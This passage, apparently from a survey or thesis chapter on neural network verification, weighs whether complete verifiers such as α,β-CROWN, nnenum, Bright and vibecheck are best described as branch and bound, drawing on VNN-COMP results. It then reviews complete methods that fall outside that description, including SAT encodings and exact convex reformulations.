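Verifiers with different designs used to complement each other more visibly. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, examines the 2022 competition, among others, and finds that nnenum and the verifier PeregriNN were both competitive on fully connected networks, yet each solved many problems that the other did not. A count of benchmark wins can hide this, because the overall winner may fail on problems that a weaker tool solves. The choice of benchmarks may also favour α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed seven of the 25 in 2025.

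### Is the description too broad?

One can object that any method that divides a problem into cases could be called branch and bound. Even plain enumeration fits if every unfinished subproblem has a lower bound of minus infinity, as in nnenum's exact mode. All eleven tools with a complete mode would then qualify, but the label would mean only that they consider cases, which is expected for an NP-complete problem.

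The objection is right about this loose reading. The description becomes more specific if it requires a bound that can prune unfinished subproblems, and NNV and n2v then fit it only in part. But even this stricter description does not predict how well a tool performs. Bright and α,β-CROWN both combine bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound, and Bright draws on the papers behind α,β-CROWN for its bounds, but Bright proved 89 CIFAR-100 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. α,β-CROWN also uses cuts and has had years of development, while Bright is still at an early stage.

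The argument for describing verifiers as branch and bound is that it identifies parts researchers can exchange, which the general idea of dividing a problem does not. Several of the experiments above measured the benefit of such exchanges. Planet's constraints made Gurobi competitive with Planet, FSB roughly halved β-CROWN's average time on the Base network, and CPLEX's cuts let bound propagation settle the last Base properties. Lookahead helped in both Marabou and α,β-CROWN, though unevenly.

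The competition provides more examples of reuse but does not measure its effect. nnenum gained linear bounds similar to CROWN's. ACT's search combines ideas from Oliva, ABONN and the work of Ren and colleagues, though ACT's developers also worked on some of these methods.

vibecheck is the most striking case. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, combining known techniques with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. It finished second with 2,279 points, against 2,344 for α,β-CROWN. This suggests that the parts are well enough understood to be rebuilt and recombined quickly. Since the code of α,β-CROWN and several other verifiers is public, however, the result does not show that the abstract description was what made this possible.

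Replacing a verifier's bound or branching rule keeps its proofs sound as long as the new part is valid by itself, but it can hurt its speed. Lu and Kumar's branching model had to be retrained for new bounds, and adding relaxations directly slowed nnenum down. Some useful parts, such as the learned conflicts that PICID added to Marabou, are not part of the basic branch and bound procedure.

### Complete methods at or beyond the edge

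The stricter description also excludes some complete methods:

- **SAT encodings of binarized networks.** If the inputs are discrete and all weights and activations are +1 or −1, a Boolean formula can describe the whole network exactly, and a SAT solver can decide the property without a numerical relaxation. The competition does not test this approach: its binarized traffic-sign networks also take ordinary images as input, and no tool proved any of their properties in either year.
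- **Algorithms for two-level lattice networks.** Such a network outputs the largest of M values, each of which is the smallest of several linear functions. To prove that the output never exceeds a limit, one can check each of the M values with one linear program, so this direction needs no search tree.
- **Enumeration of linear pieces.** A method can list all the regions on which the network is linear and minimise f on each, without using bounds to skip any of them.
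- **Exact convex reformulations.** Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, discusses a completely positive program, a type of convex problem that describes a ReLU network with no relaxation gap. It needs no splits, but solving it is itself NP-hard. Rosen therefore solves a relaxation of it, which often matched the exact minimum in experiments but does not always do so, and is therefore incomplete on its own.
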